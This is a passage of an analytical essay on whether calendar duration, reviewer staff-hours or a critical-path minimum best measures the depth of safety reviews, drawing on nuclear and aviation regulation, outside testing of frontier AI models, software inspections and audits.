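# Calendar Duration and Reviewer Effort as Measures of How Deep a Regulatory Review Is

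## What a safety review does and what can be measured about it

In a safety review, people who did not build a product examine whether it is safe enough to use. Governments require such reviews for nuclear reactors and airliners, and in the past few years outside testers have begun to do something similar for frontier (the most capable) AI models. The reviews vary widely in length. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took almost 44 months to review a small reactor from NuScale Power. NRC records date the application 31 December 2016 and the final safety evaluation 28 August 2020. For AI models, the longest kind of test described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, takes "several weeks".

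Neither figure shows how much work anyone did. Forty-four months might mean a large team working at full capacity, or a small one that spent much of the time waiting for answers. A few weeks might mean two people with a laptop or forty with a data centre. People who live near a reactor also care less about the amount of work than about whether the reviewers would have caught a serious flaw.

### How reviewers work

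Most reviews have the same four steps. The applicant (the company whose reactor, aircraft or model is under review) makes a case that its product is safe, and reviewers read it. They ask questions where the case is weak. They check some of the claims themselves, perhaps by redoing a calculation or running their own test. Then someone decides whether to approve the product. The middle two steps tend to repeat. In each cycle, called a review round, reviewers raise a question, the applicant answers or changes the product, and reviewers check the result.

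According to White and Lutz's *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (2024), NRC staff first check that an application is complete enough to review, which takes up to 30 days for a construction permit. They then review the applicant's safety analysis, including its accident scenarios and the features of the site. If something is missing, they can send a request for additional information, a formal written question that the applicant must answer on the record. The answers become supplements to the application, according to the NRC's *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the NuScale US600 Design*. Staff can also audit the applicant's working papers directly, which sometimes avoids a long exchange of letters over a misunderstood question. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then reviews both the applicant's work and the staff's. A construction permit also requires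 environmental and financial reviews and a hearing before the commissioners vote. The standard throughout is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which does not require proof that an accident is impossible.

Even within the NRC, "a reactor review" can mean several different jobs, and their lengths are not directly comparable. A construction permit lets the applicant build on the basis of a preliminary design. Running the reactor requires a separate operating licence, for which the applicant applies once the plant is mostly built. A combined licence authorises both construction and operation. A design certification, which is what NuScale wanted, approves a complete reactor design independent of any site but does not permit anyone to build it. It lasts 15 years and is renewable, according to the NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors*. Certification is valuable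 because, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, a standard design can be used at many sites "without reopening or repeating the review".

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews a proposed aircraft design and how the manufacturer plans to show that it meets the rules. Ground and flight tests follow, along with an evaluation of the maintenance the aircraft will need. According to the FAA, this takes five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five for an amended version of an existing type. The agency has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff for this work, but they cover nearly all US civil aircraft, engines and propellers, so the total doesn't show how many people reviewed any one airliner. The FAA also delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees,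 who make compliance findings on its behalf. If the FAA approves the design, it issues a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design still needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can enter service.

Outside evaluators of AI models work more like testing laboratories. The AI Security Institute starts with automated tests, which consist of question sets and tasks in which the model acts as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. These take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Worrying results trigger slower work by hand, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model or get around its safeguards. In the most serious cases, the institute may also run experiments to test whether the model makes people better at a harmful task. It described this sequence as a pilot and an ideal to work towards. The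 evaluators report to the developer, which is in the applicant's position but takes the fourth step of the review itself, deciding whether to release the model. The institute thought the science "too nascent" for its tests to serve as certification.

### Voluntary tests and licences

Most outside reviews of AI models are voluntary tests, and a developer needs no licence from the testers. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and that the government invites developers to take part but does not compel them. A month later the White House had not published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). The government's AI safety centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation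 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department, though *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) describes a recent request that its officials report informally to a White House office.

Also in September, six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House that includes independent audits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no means of enforcement was announced. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, those auditors have no deadline for finishing.

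Britain's institute depends on developers choosing to share a model early, and for a time the US government asked American developers not to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays an October newspaper report that Washington has dropped that request. The European Union goes further than either country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks from them. However, the code of practice that explains how to comply is voluntary, and the Act does not require a licence before release.

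Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A short AI review may therefore mean that the evaluators needed little time, or only that the developer gave them a short access window, which is the period when an outside evaluator can test a model before its release.

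### Inputs, coverage and depth

*Calendar duration* is the time from the start of a review to its decision, including time when nobody is working on it. It is the easiest measure to find because it takes only two dates, but someone has to choose them. NuScale's 44 months end at the staff's final safety evaluation; the certification came later, because the NRC issues certifications by making a rule. Much of the work can also happen before the review starts. Reactor companies often spend a long time with NRC staff before they apply, and some of the reports they submit in that period get formal safety findings that the application can later cite. The AI Security Institute designs, reviews and approves its tests before it receives the model, so that it can run them immediately. The calendar duration of either review doesn't include this preparation.

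*Reviewer effort* is the work reviewers put in, counted in staff-hours. A staff-hour is one hour of work by one reviewer. Regulators that bill applicants by the hour, such as the NRC, have records of these hours.

*Expertise* is what those reviewers know how to do, and it has no natural unit. An hour from a reactor fuel specialist and an hour from a generalist both count as one staff-hour, even though the specialist's hour is much more useful for a question about fuel.

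*Test resources* are the equipment, model access, computing power and test time that reviewers use to check claims themselves. They can matter as much as the hours reviewers spend. The AI Security Institute considers it essential to test a version of the model without its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, because safeguards can hide what a model can do.

*Coverage* is the share of safety-relevant claims that someone independent of the developer examined. Calculating it requires a list of those claims. A reactor's safety analysis report is a reasonable source for the list, but people disagree much more about what to list for an AI model. Coverage also doesn't measure how carefully anyone examined the claims, so a reviewer who skims every page of an application has covered all of it.

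*Review depth* is how thoroughly reviewers examined the claims that matter for safety, and how likely they were to find a serious flaw.

Computer security has written guidance on how some of these are related. Common Criteria (2012), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, ties greater assurance to greater evaluation effort. The extra effort can go into examining more of the product (scope), examining its design in finer detail (depth), or working in a more structured and formal way (rigour). Its "scope" is close to coverage, while its "depth" and "rigour" are both parts of review depth in the wider sense. The standard also aims for the minimum effort that gives the assurance needed. Brundage and colleagues instead rank AI audits by how much access auditors get and how little they rely on the company's word. They define four assurance levels and judge the top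 two not yet feasible.

Duration, effort, expertise and test resources are inputs to a review, and a careful manager could record most of them on the day it ends. Depth is harder to measure because part of it is the probability that this team, working this way, would have found a serious flaw if there was one. Nobody observes that probability directly, and a clean result is a poor guide to it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one product in ten has a serious flaw, that a deep review catches 90% of these flaws and a shallow one 30%, and that neither raises false alarms. The deep review will come back clean 91 times in 100 and the shallow one 97 times, so it is nearly impossible to tell from a single clean report which kind of review took place. But about one in 91 products approved after the deep review will still have a serious flaw, compared with about one in 14 after the shallow review.

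AI testers face a similar problem. The AI Security Institute lists as an open question how far results from its quick tests can substitute for results from its slow ones, since a quick test may miss something a slow one would find.

So people use things they can count instead. One NRC assessment of new-reactor reviews collected their cost, the number of questions staff had asked and the number of audits. It was meant to find out whether reviews had adapted to safer designs, and it looked closely at cases that seemed overly burdensome. Someone worried about lax regulation could see the same high counts as a good sign.

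### How effort and time are related

Effort and duration are linked by simple bookkeeping:

reviewer effort = average number of reviewers × hours each works per month × months

This identity holds for any review, as long as the averages are taken over the whole calendar duration, including idle months. People who quote how long a review took usually leave out two of the three terms on the right. Three invented reviews show how much this omission can hide.

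| Review | Average number of reviewers | Hours each per month | Months | Effort (staff-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 120 | 40 | 24,000 |
| B | 50 | 120 | 40 | 240,000 |
| C | 50 | 120 | 4 | 24,000 |

Reviews A and B both last 40 months, but B takes ten times as much work. C takes the same amount of work as A but lasts only four months. Headcount alone is also a poor guide to the amount of work, since A's total hours would be the same with 50 reviewers who each worked on it for 12 hours a month.

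The identity also implies that a review with ten times as many reviewers takes a tenth as many months if total effort stays the same. But 50 people may not be able to do in four months what five people do in 40, and they may not find the same flaws.

People who compare reviews disagree about which of these quantities to use. Some use time and consider a longer review deeper. Others use effort, measured in staff-hours. A third group expects a review to take some minimum time however many reviewers there are, because some steps cannot start until others finish. The longest chain of such steps, called the critical path, sets the shortest possible duration. A fourth group thinks coverage matters most and asks which claims were examined by someone independent of the developer.

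## The case for elapsed time as a measure of depth

People who judge a review's depth by how long it took argue that outsiders need time to understand something they did not build. Reviewers start out knowing less about the product than the applicant's engineers do. They learn by reading, asking and testing, and their questions are better in the third month than in the first because by then they know where the design is unusual. An assumption that looked harmless on a first reading may look odd on a second. Adding staff doesn't obviously speed up this learning, since fifty reviewers who first see a reactor design on Monday have each had only a week with it by the following Monday.

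Reviewers also find things they didn't plan for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that AI developers give outside evaluators deep access to their systems, staff and documents. The terms would include a way to request more access later, because evaluators may not be able to predict everything they will need. An evaluator gains very little from making such a request on the last day of a review.

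Disagreement can also be slow to surface. An engineer who suspects a problem has to check it, write it down and find someone with the authority to act. In September 2022 the FAA set out a clear way for manufacturers' employees who make findings on its behalf to speak to its certification officials at any time. This is most useful before approval, when the agency can still withhold the certificate.

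Evidence can also arrive from outside while a review is open, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX 7. In 2020, after two fatal crashes of another MAX model, Congress passed a law on aircraft certification, which a review that ended in 2019 could not have applied. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also made recommendations. Before approving the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) required changes that addressed both the law and the recommendations, including updates to the flight-control software and crew alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system.

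Elapsed time is also hard to misstate, since the dates of the application and the decision are normally public. The organisation under scrutiny usually reports its own staff-hours, and outsiders rarely see the timesheets, so a manager could inflate the hours by booking training and meetings to the project.

This advantage is smaller for AI reviews. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published access windows with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. Many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. Published figures can also be ambiguous. For one evaluation by METR, a research group that tests what models can do on their own, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted working days.

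### Who relies on elapsed time

The FAA uses elapsed time to explain its work to the public. It says it spent about five years certifying the original 737 MAX, from Boeing's application in January 2012 to March 2017. That is at the long end of the agency's usual range for an amended certificate. For the MAX 7, the agency cites "almost a decade of extensive review". It also lists subjects its staff worked on or reviewed directly, such as flight controls and human factors. But it gives no staff-hours, so the duration is the only measure readers have of the total amount of work.

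AI evaluators more often cite elapsed time as a reason to trust their own results less. METR noted that it had done one evaluation in "only three weeks". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has a policy of publishing how long it had access and, if its resources were insufficient, how that likely affected its judgement of the risk. Evaluators have an interest in longer access, but they also know which tests they had to leave out, and Apollo gave up the chance to publish a verdict when it declined.

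### Rules that set a period

Two documents from 2025 respond to the complaint about short windows with the same figure. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, commits developers who sign it to giving evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and the test method, including how new the method is. The chapter gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate" (four working weeks) for most risks and methods.

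The 20-day figure is weaker than a legal minimum because it is an example and covers only "most" cases. A developer who allows ten days to repeat a familiar test on a slightly changed model has not obviously broken the commitment. The appendix gives no reason for choosing 20 days over 10 or 40. It lists time alongside access to the model, information about it, computing power, engineering support and staff, so a developer cannot meet the commitment just by waiting four weeks.

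Signatories also agree to provide these resources to independent outside evaluators. They can go without them only if the model is about as safe as a model already accepted as a safe reference, or if they search for qualified evaluators but fail to appoint any.

The second document is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises its conditions for a credible independent evaluation. Evaluators need enough technical access, enough computing power for exploratory tests, "sufficient time for thorough assessment" and control over their methods and how they present the results. miclchen quotes AEF-1 as stating that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems".

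AEF-1's "necessary" is stronger than the Code's "appropriate", but it applies only to substantially novel systems and is qualified by "often". Neither sentence rules out a shorter test.

The matching numbers are also weaker support for 20 days than they look, because they are probably not independent estimates of how long a good test takes. The Code came out in July 2025, and the evaluators who wrote AEF-1 were almost certainly familiar with it. The forum's founding members include METR and SecureBio, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

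### What Charnock and colleagues propose

The Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make the term concrete. They surveyed public evaluation reports, existing standards and recommendations, then research on more experimental methods. They sorted what they found into three access levels, drawing on expert discussions and the Code's definitions.

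| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some internal data and can train the model further on their own examples | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators have full access to the model's internal states | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

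Time varies less across the levels than the other two columns do. AL1 and AL2 both allow 20 days, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outside evaluators longer. AL3 allows more because its methods are experimental and evaluators have more material to study. The levels are an interpretation of the Code, informed by current practice rather than by measurements of how many flaws evaluators find per extra week. The paper sometimes describes the 20 days as a requirement, which is stronger than the Code's text.

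The paper is more useful on what evaluators do with the time. In one to three weeks, they can try basic prompts, public question sets and simple red-teaming, which often find only the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build the software that lets a model attempt a particular task, or re-run tests that failed. This matters because a model's score depends heavily on how testers set it up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail a task without tools often succeed with a better set-up. A rushed tester may therefore report that a model lacks a dangerous ability that more work could have revealed.

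Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to supervise the evaluators for longer and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much during the four weeks that customers get a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

Charnock and colleagues think deeper access could partly make up for a short window. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words need fewer samples to get a reliable result. But they don't treat time, access and information as interchangeable in general. Evaluators typically need more time to use extra access, and extra information is less useful to a team that has no time to read it.

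The argument about elapsed time depends on Charnock and colleagues' assumption that staffing stays constant, so that a longer window always means more expert hours. They give good reasons to want more of those hours. But a larger team could put in the same number in a shorter window, and they don't show whether it would do worse.

### Tests with more time or computing power

If reviewers find more when they have longer, the same testers should find more when they repeat a test with a larger allowance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this, but it varied computing power instead of days. It measured computing power in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

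One of AISI's tests is a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models on two simulated attacks, a 32-step one on a corporate network and a 7-step one on an industrial control system. Each time the researchers multiplied the token budget by the same factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, and they saw no plateau.

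The effect extends beyond long attacks. In AISI results reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. On software tasks, success rates increased by about 25% when the token budget rose from one million to ten million.

A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have underestimated these models. That supports the general claim that shallow tests miss things, but it is weak evidence for longer reviews, because although a larger budget means a longer run, a tester with enough computers can do many runs at the same time.

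*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) offers some evidence from people too. In its experiment, participants with sufficient time for a task were better than those with insufficient time at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy and which side they took. A difference this large would be very unlikely if time had no effect (F(1, 381) = 23.29, p < 0.001). Access to an AI model may also have mattered. Among participants with sufficient time, those who could use one throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, against 44.3% for those without one, though the researchers urge caution about that result. The participants were not safety reviewers, and they had extra working time on one task rather than extra weeks to reconsider it.

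*Into the Unknown* (2026) found no link between how long AI agents ran and the quality of their submissions, either across agents or for a given agent. Nine agents each attempted research problems from 15 papers. The slowest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, ran for a median of 19.5 hours and was still among the weakest. But the researchers only observed how long each agent ran. An agent may run longer because a problem is hard or because it is stuck, which would hide any benefit from the extra hours. Regulators' records have the same weakness. Troubled applications probably take longer to review, so comparing long reviews with short ones can't show whether the extra time helped.

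None of these studies varied the number of days while keeping the hours the same. Testing the argument from time requires that comparison, because second looks, dissent and late evidence are supposed to depend on days rather than hours. Testers could plant flaws in an AI model and give two equally skilled teams 400 hours each to find them, with one team working over two weeks and the other over eight.

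### Waiting and suspended work

The main objection to elapsed time is that it keeps growing when nobody is reviewing. An application can sit in a queue, an applicant can take six months to answer a question, or a regulator can suspend a review while the company redesigns a part. The MAX 7's decade included design changes and extra analysis as well as the FAA's checking, and the agency's figure does not separate them. Short AI reviews have the same problem, since, as miclchen warns, an evaluator who gets access seven days before launch may not have seven days to evaluate the model.

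Taken literally, elapsed time gives absurd results as a measure of depth. A reactor design that waits two years in a queue before a one-year review would count as three times as deeply reviewed as one that gets the same review immediately.

Waiting has some value. The 2020 law would have applied to the MAX 7 even if nobody had worked on the application that year. But reviewers can't count on useful evidence turning up during a delay, and a regulator can also order changes after approval.

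A better defense of minimum periods is that they are meant as a necessary condition for depth, not as proof of it. Four days of access are probably too few to evaluate a new kind of model well, even though four weeks don't guarantee a good evaluation. The Code fits this reading, since it asks for adequate staff, computing power and access as well as time.

The reply is persuasive, but it supports a much weaker claim than the original. If a minimum amount of time is necessary, elapsed time can show that a review was too short, but not which of two sufficiently long reviews was deeper. The MAX 7's decade would therefore not by itself be evidence of a deeper review than the original MAX's five years. The minimum also varies by team. A team like AISI's, with tests ready in advance, may need less than 20 business days, while a team that must write its tests from scratch may need more.

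## The case for staff effort as a measure of depth

Reviewers find flaws by working, for example by noticing that a number in a calculation looks wrong and redoing the calculation. Calendar time matters only because people can work during it. Those who measure depth in staff-hours therefore argue that hours track the cause of a review's findings more closely than months do. Time in a queue adds no staff-hours, so a review isn't rated as deeper because it sat idle.

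Hours also add up across people, so if effort is the measure of depth, a large team working for a few months can review about as deeply as a small team that spends the same total hours over several years. Larger teams do lose some time to coordination. Still, this view appeals to anyone who wants a review to be both deep and quick.

The NRC's bills to applicants record its staff hours. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) calls the cost of a review the "most meaningful indicator" of how much the agency requires, because cost reflects total staff time. This is the assessment of an industry group, not the NRC. The paper's cost figures include fees from before the application arrived, a period that calendar duration leaves out.

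Fees are an imperfect measure of hours because the hourly rate changes from year to year, and the institute adjusted old fees for general inflation instead of converting them back into hours. If the NRC's rate rose faster than prices, the adjusted fees overstate the growth in work. The institute also used its figures to argue that reviews had become too burdensome. It treats cost as a good measure of how much work staff did, which is a weaker claim than saying the extra work made anyone safer.

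Testing the larger claim requires a field that records both the hours reviewers spent and the flaws they missed. Reactor reviews are a poor test because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. Software engineers and financial auditors have come closer to recording both.

### Reading speed and defects found

A software inspection is a formal reading of a program or design document by a small team. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure that IBM used. About four people prepare alone and then go through the material together. For operating systems and similar programs, Fagan suggested that the meeting cover about 130 lines of design or 150 lines of code an hour. A full inspection, including the repairs, took 90 to 100 staff-hours.

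Fagan also found that most teams got worse at finding errors after two hours and recovered after doing something else, so he advised at most two sessions a day of up to two hours each. Even here, how much a team achieved in an hour depended partly on when it did the work.

In one of Fagan's cases, inspectors at the insurer Aetna found 38 errors per thousand lines in a business program. Later tests turned up eight more, and six months of use turned up none, so the inspectors had caught 82% of the known errors. They had covered more than 500 lines an hour, several times the pace Fagan suggested for operating systems. The hours a careful review takes evidently depend on how hard the material is.

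Later researchers compared fast and slow readings directly. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where it took an average of 1.1 staff-hours to find a defect. Meetings had a two-hour limit, so teams with more pages had to go faster, and faster teams found fewer defects per page. But defects take time to discuss, so some meetings may have been slow because the inspectors were finding more of them.

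Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, accounted for developers' ability because better programmers may also choose to read more slowly. They analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work, and reading speed still affected the share of defects removed. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. This is good evidence that rushing makes reviews less effective, though these developers were not independent reviewers.

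Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, went further and assigned reviewers at random. They followed 88 inspections of code for a real product at Lucent Technologies over 18 months. For each piece of code, they drew one, two or four reviewers per team, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They recorded working days, staff-hours and defects separately, which comparisons of safety reviews usually don't do.

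In Porter and colleagues' study, larger inspection teams used more staff-hours but took no more days. Two reviewers found more defects than one, but teams of four found no more defects than teams of two, so the extra hours made no measurable difference. Reviewers on the same team rarely found the same defects, so duplication doesn't explain this. Larger teams did dismiss more suspected defects at their meetings, and some of those may have been real. The samples were small, with only seven one-person and 13 four-person inspections.

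The same experiment is some evidence against measuring depth by time. Two teams inspected some of the code, and sometimes the author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started. With two-person teams, requiring these repairs doubled the typical wait from 10 working days to 20, while the reviewers' effort stayed about the same. Porter and colleagues found no reliable increase in the defects detected, but they stopped using this arrangement after four inspections because it took so long, and that is too few to settle the question.

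### Several teams on the same document

Another way to spend more hours is to have several small teams read the same document separately and then merge their lists of faults. Martin and Tsai proposed this in *N-Fold Inspection* (1990) and tried it in a pilot study. Teams of three final-year engineering students each had six hours to review a 22-page description of a railway control system, in which Martin and Tsai had planted 99 faults.

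Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, repeated the experiment with nine teams. According to Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, one team found 35.1% of the faults on average and all nine together found 77.8%. One team's work took 18 staff-hours, and all nine teams' work took 162. Nine teams can work on the same afternoon, so finding the extra faults takes more effort but need not take more calendar time. However, it took nine times the work to find a little over twice as many faults.

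Kantorowitz and colleagues got similar results with much shorter documents. In a two-page description of software for a costume shop, one team of final-year students found 38.9% of the faults, and seven teams together found 83.3%. The researchers also checked whether the teams had run out of time, and found that teams given 40 minutes did about as well as teams given 20. Adding time and adding teams both increase staff-hours, but extra time made almost no difference, while extra teams kept finding new faults.

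These gains are hard to reconcile with the Lucent result, where doubling a team from two reviewers to four didn't help. One likely reason is the number of faults in each product. The railway document averaged more than four planted faults per page, while Porter and colleagues suggest that their code may have had relatively few defects. Extra reviewers probably help less when a product's makers have already checked it well, as regulators hope they have.

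### Independent reviewers and shared blind spots

A simple formula gives the ideal case. Suppose each reviewer examines the whole product and has probability p of finding a particular flaw. Suppose also that the reviewers are independent, so that knowing whether one of them found the flaw tells you nothing about whether another did. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all N reviewers miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one finds it is

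P(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A group of reviewers can be very likely to find a problem that each of them would probably miss alone. If p, the chance that one reviewer finds a given problem, is 0.3, then five reviewers working independently have a chance of 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, and ten have a chance of about 97%.

In the formula, every reviewer reads the whole product, so ten reviewers put in ten times the hours of one. If they divide the product into ten parts, the total effort is only one reading, and each flaw still has one 30% chance of being caught. The chance may be lower for a flaw in how two parts interact, since no reviewer has read both. Spreading a fixed number of hours over more people makes a review quicker but, under the formula, no deeper.

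Real teams also find fewer faults than the formula predicts. With p set to 0.351, the average for one team in the railway experiment, nine independent teams should have found 98% of the faults, but they found 77.8%.

The shortfall arises because some faults are much harder to find than others. In one costume-shop experiment, none of the 18 faults was found by all seven teams, and every team missed the same three. Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a model in which one team's chance of finding a fault falls steadily from 0.9 for the easiest fault to zero for those that no number of similar teams would find. They estimated that final-year students could find at most about 80% of all faults, but this figure is rough, since their own seven-team average was slightly higher. *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, which compares ways to estimate how many defects a document contains, also recommends a model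 in which some defects are easier to detect than others.

A flaw can be hard to find because it is subtle, or because everyone looking for it had the same training. If all the reviewers trained on one type of reactor, they may all accept an assumption that is wrong for a new type. Copies of a single AI model working as reviewers would be an extreme case of shared training.

Suppose a shared assumption hides 25% of flaws from every reviewer, and each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of finding any other flaw. One reviewer's overall chance of finding a given flaw is still 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. The chance that at least one of N reviewers finds it is 0.75 × (1 − 0.6^N).

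| Reviewers | Fully independent | With a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 75% |

With one reviewer, the two cases look the same. With ten, the independent group misses about 3% of flaws and the group with the blind spot misses about 25%, for the same number of staff-hours. Adding more reviewers with the same training could not bring the second group's miss rate below 25%.

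Hiring a reviewer who doesn't share the assumption would help much more. After nine reviewers with the blind spot, a tenth like them raises the chance of finding a flaw by about 0.3 percentage points. A tenth who also finds 30% of flaws but doesn't share the assumption raises it by nearly eight points. Either reviewer would add the same number of hours to the total.

### Hours in financial audits

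Software experiments are small, and many of their subjects were students. Financial auditing offers thousands of real reviews, in which outside accountants check a company's accounts. Researchers rarely see the auditors' hours because only Korea and Greece disclose them, according to *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality* (Kim and Jeong, 2022).

*Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) used the hours worked on 9,738 Greek audits from 1994 to 2002. The accounts contained no planted errors, so the study looked for signs that managers had inflated profits. One sign involves accruals, which are amounts counted in this year's profit although the cash moves in another year. Managers have some discretion over accruals, so unusual ones, which the company's ordinary business doesn't explain, can be a sign of inflated profits. Where auditors worked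 fewer hours, unusual accruals raised profits more often than they lowered them, and the increases were larger. Companies were also more likely to adjust their results upwards to avoid reporting a loss.

Such records are hard to interpret because auditors spend longer on clients they distrust. That habit would tend to make long audits go with worse accounts. Caramanis and Lennox found the opposite, so the habit can't easily explain their result. Their result also held when they controlled statistically for the possibility that hours and inflated profits affect each other. But managers who intend to inflate profits may prefer an auditor who doesn't stay long, and that bias could still produce the result.

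A legal change in Korea came closer to an experiment. After an accounting scandal at a large shipbuilder, a new law introduced standard audit hours, based on factors such as the company's size and complexity, for financial years starting after 1 November 2018. The law raised hours whether or not the auditor had become suspicious of the client. Kim and Jeong found that unusual accruals shrank after the change, and shrank more where hours had risen more.

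This is better evidence that effort improves audits, but the rule took effect in the same year that the largest listed companies began to need a full audit of their internal accounting controls instead of a lighter review. Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* reports doubts about whether the hours caused the improvement, and an accounting professor's objection to setting uniform hours.

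Additional hours also seem to help only up to a point. Kim and Jeong describe earlier Korean research in which Shin and Jeong compared audit hours with the averages that the accountants' institute had published for similar companies. Additional hours were associated with smaller unusual accruals when auditors had worked less than the average, but the difference was not significant when they had already worked more. Like elapsed time, hours may therefore be most useful for identifying reviews that were not thorough enough.

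### Who works the hours, and on what

A total in staff-hours counts an hour of a specialist's work the same as an hour of a novice's. Kantorowitz and colleagues also ran their missile-launcher test, a three-page document with 17 planted faults, with students who had completed only one year of study. A team of these beginners found 20.1% of the faults on average in 35 minutes, while a team of final-year students found 36% in 30 minutes. The beginners' ceiling was also lower, at about 60% of faults. If that is right, beginners would miss some faults that final-year students would find, no matter how many beginners reviewed the document.

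Rank may be a poor guide to which hours matter, so giving senior people's hours more weight may not improve the measure. In Korea, Kim and Jeong found that extra hours did not improve audits more when senior auditors worked a larger share of the total. *The Economics of Audit Production* (Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger, 2024) used confidential American data to compare roles within the audit team. The lead partner's time and experience had no association with how effective an audit was, but the time and experience of other partners, directors and managers were associated with it, as was doing more of the work before the final phase. These are only associations, and a lead partner may step in mainly when an audit is going badly, which could hide any benefit of their time. Still, a regulator that weighted hours by salary would give the most weight to the most senior person's time, which had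 no visible effect in the American study.

Reviewers can also spend hours on things that hardly matter. In the Lucent experiment, only 13% of the issues that reviewers raised while preparing were true defects. About half were false alarms, and most of the others concerned style or ease of maintenance.

The Nuclear Energy Institute makes a similar complaint about the NRC. It gives examples of staff who asked for more detail than a safety finding needed, reviewed matters the agency had already approved, or checked an application against redundant requirements. The institute's members pay the fees, so it has a motive to call a question unnecessary. Reviewers also can't always know in advance which questions will matter, and a check that finds nothing wrong may still have been worth making. But the complaint could be correct in many cases, and a bill for the total hours would not distinguish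 necessary work from unnecessary work.

When reviewers are poorly organised, more hours can even go with worse work. Aobdia, in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, compared the largest audit firms by the weaknesses American inspectors had identified in each firm's quality controls. Firms with more of these weaknesses worked more hours on their audits for the same fees, and the audits were worse.

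## The case for a minimum time set by steps that must follow one another

In the railway-document experiment, nine teams could work on the same afternoon because no team needed another's results. Much of a safety review, by contrast, must happen in order, because reviewers can't study an answer before the applicant has written it, or check a repair before the applicant has made it. Finding flaws may well depend on staff-hours, but on this view a larger team can't always complete those hours sooner. Every review then has a minimum duration, and a review that ends earlier must have left something out.

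### The critical path

An invented reactor review with five tasks shows where the minimum comes from. Each task has its own reviewer, and an arrow means that a task needs the result of the one before it:

- safety systems (6 weeks) → accident analysis (8 weeks) → electric power (3 weeks)
- instruments and controls (4 weeks) → the same accident analysis
- flood risk at the site (10 weeks), which needs nothing from the other tasks

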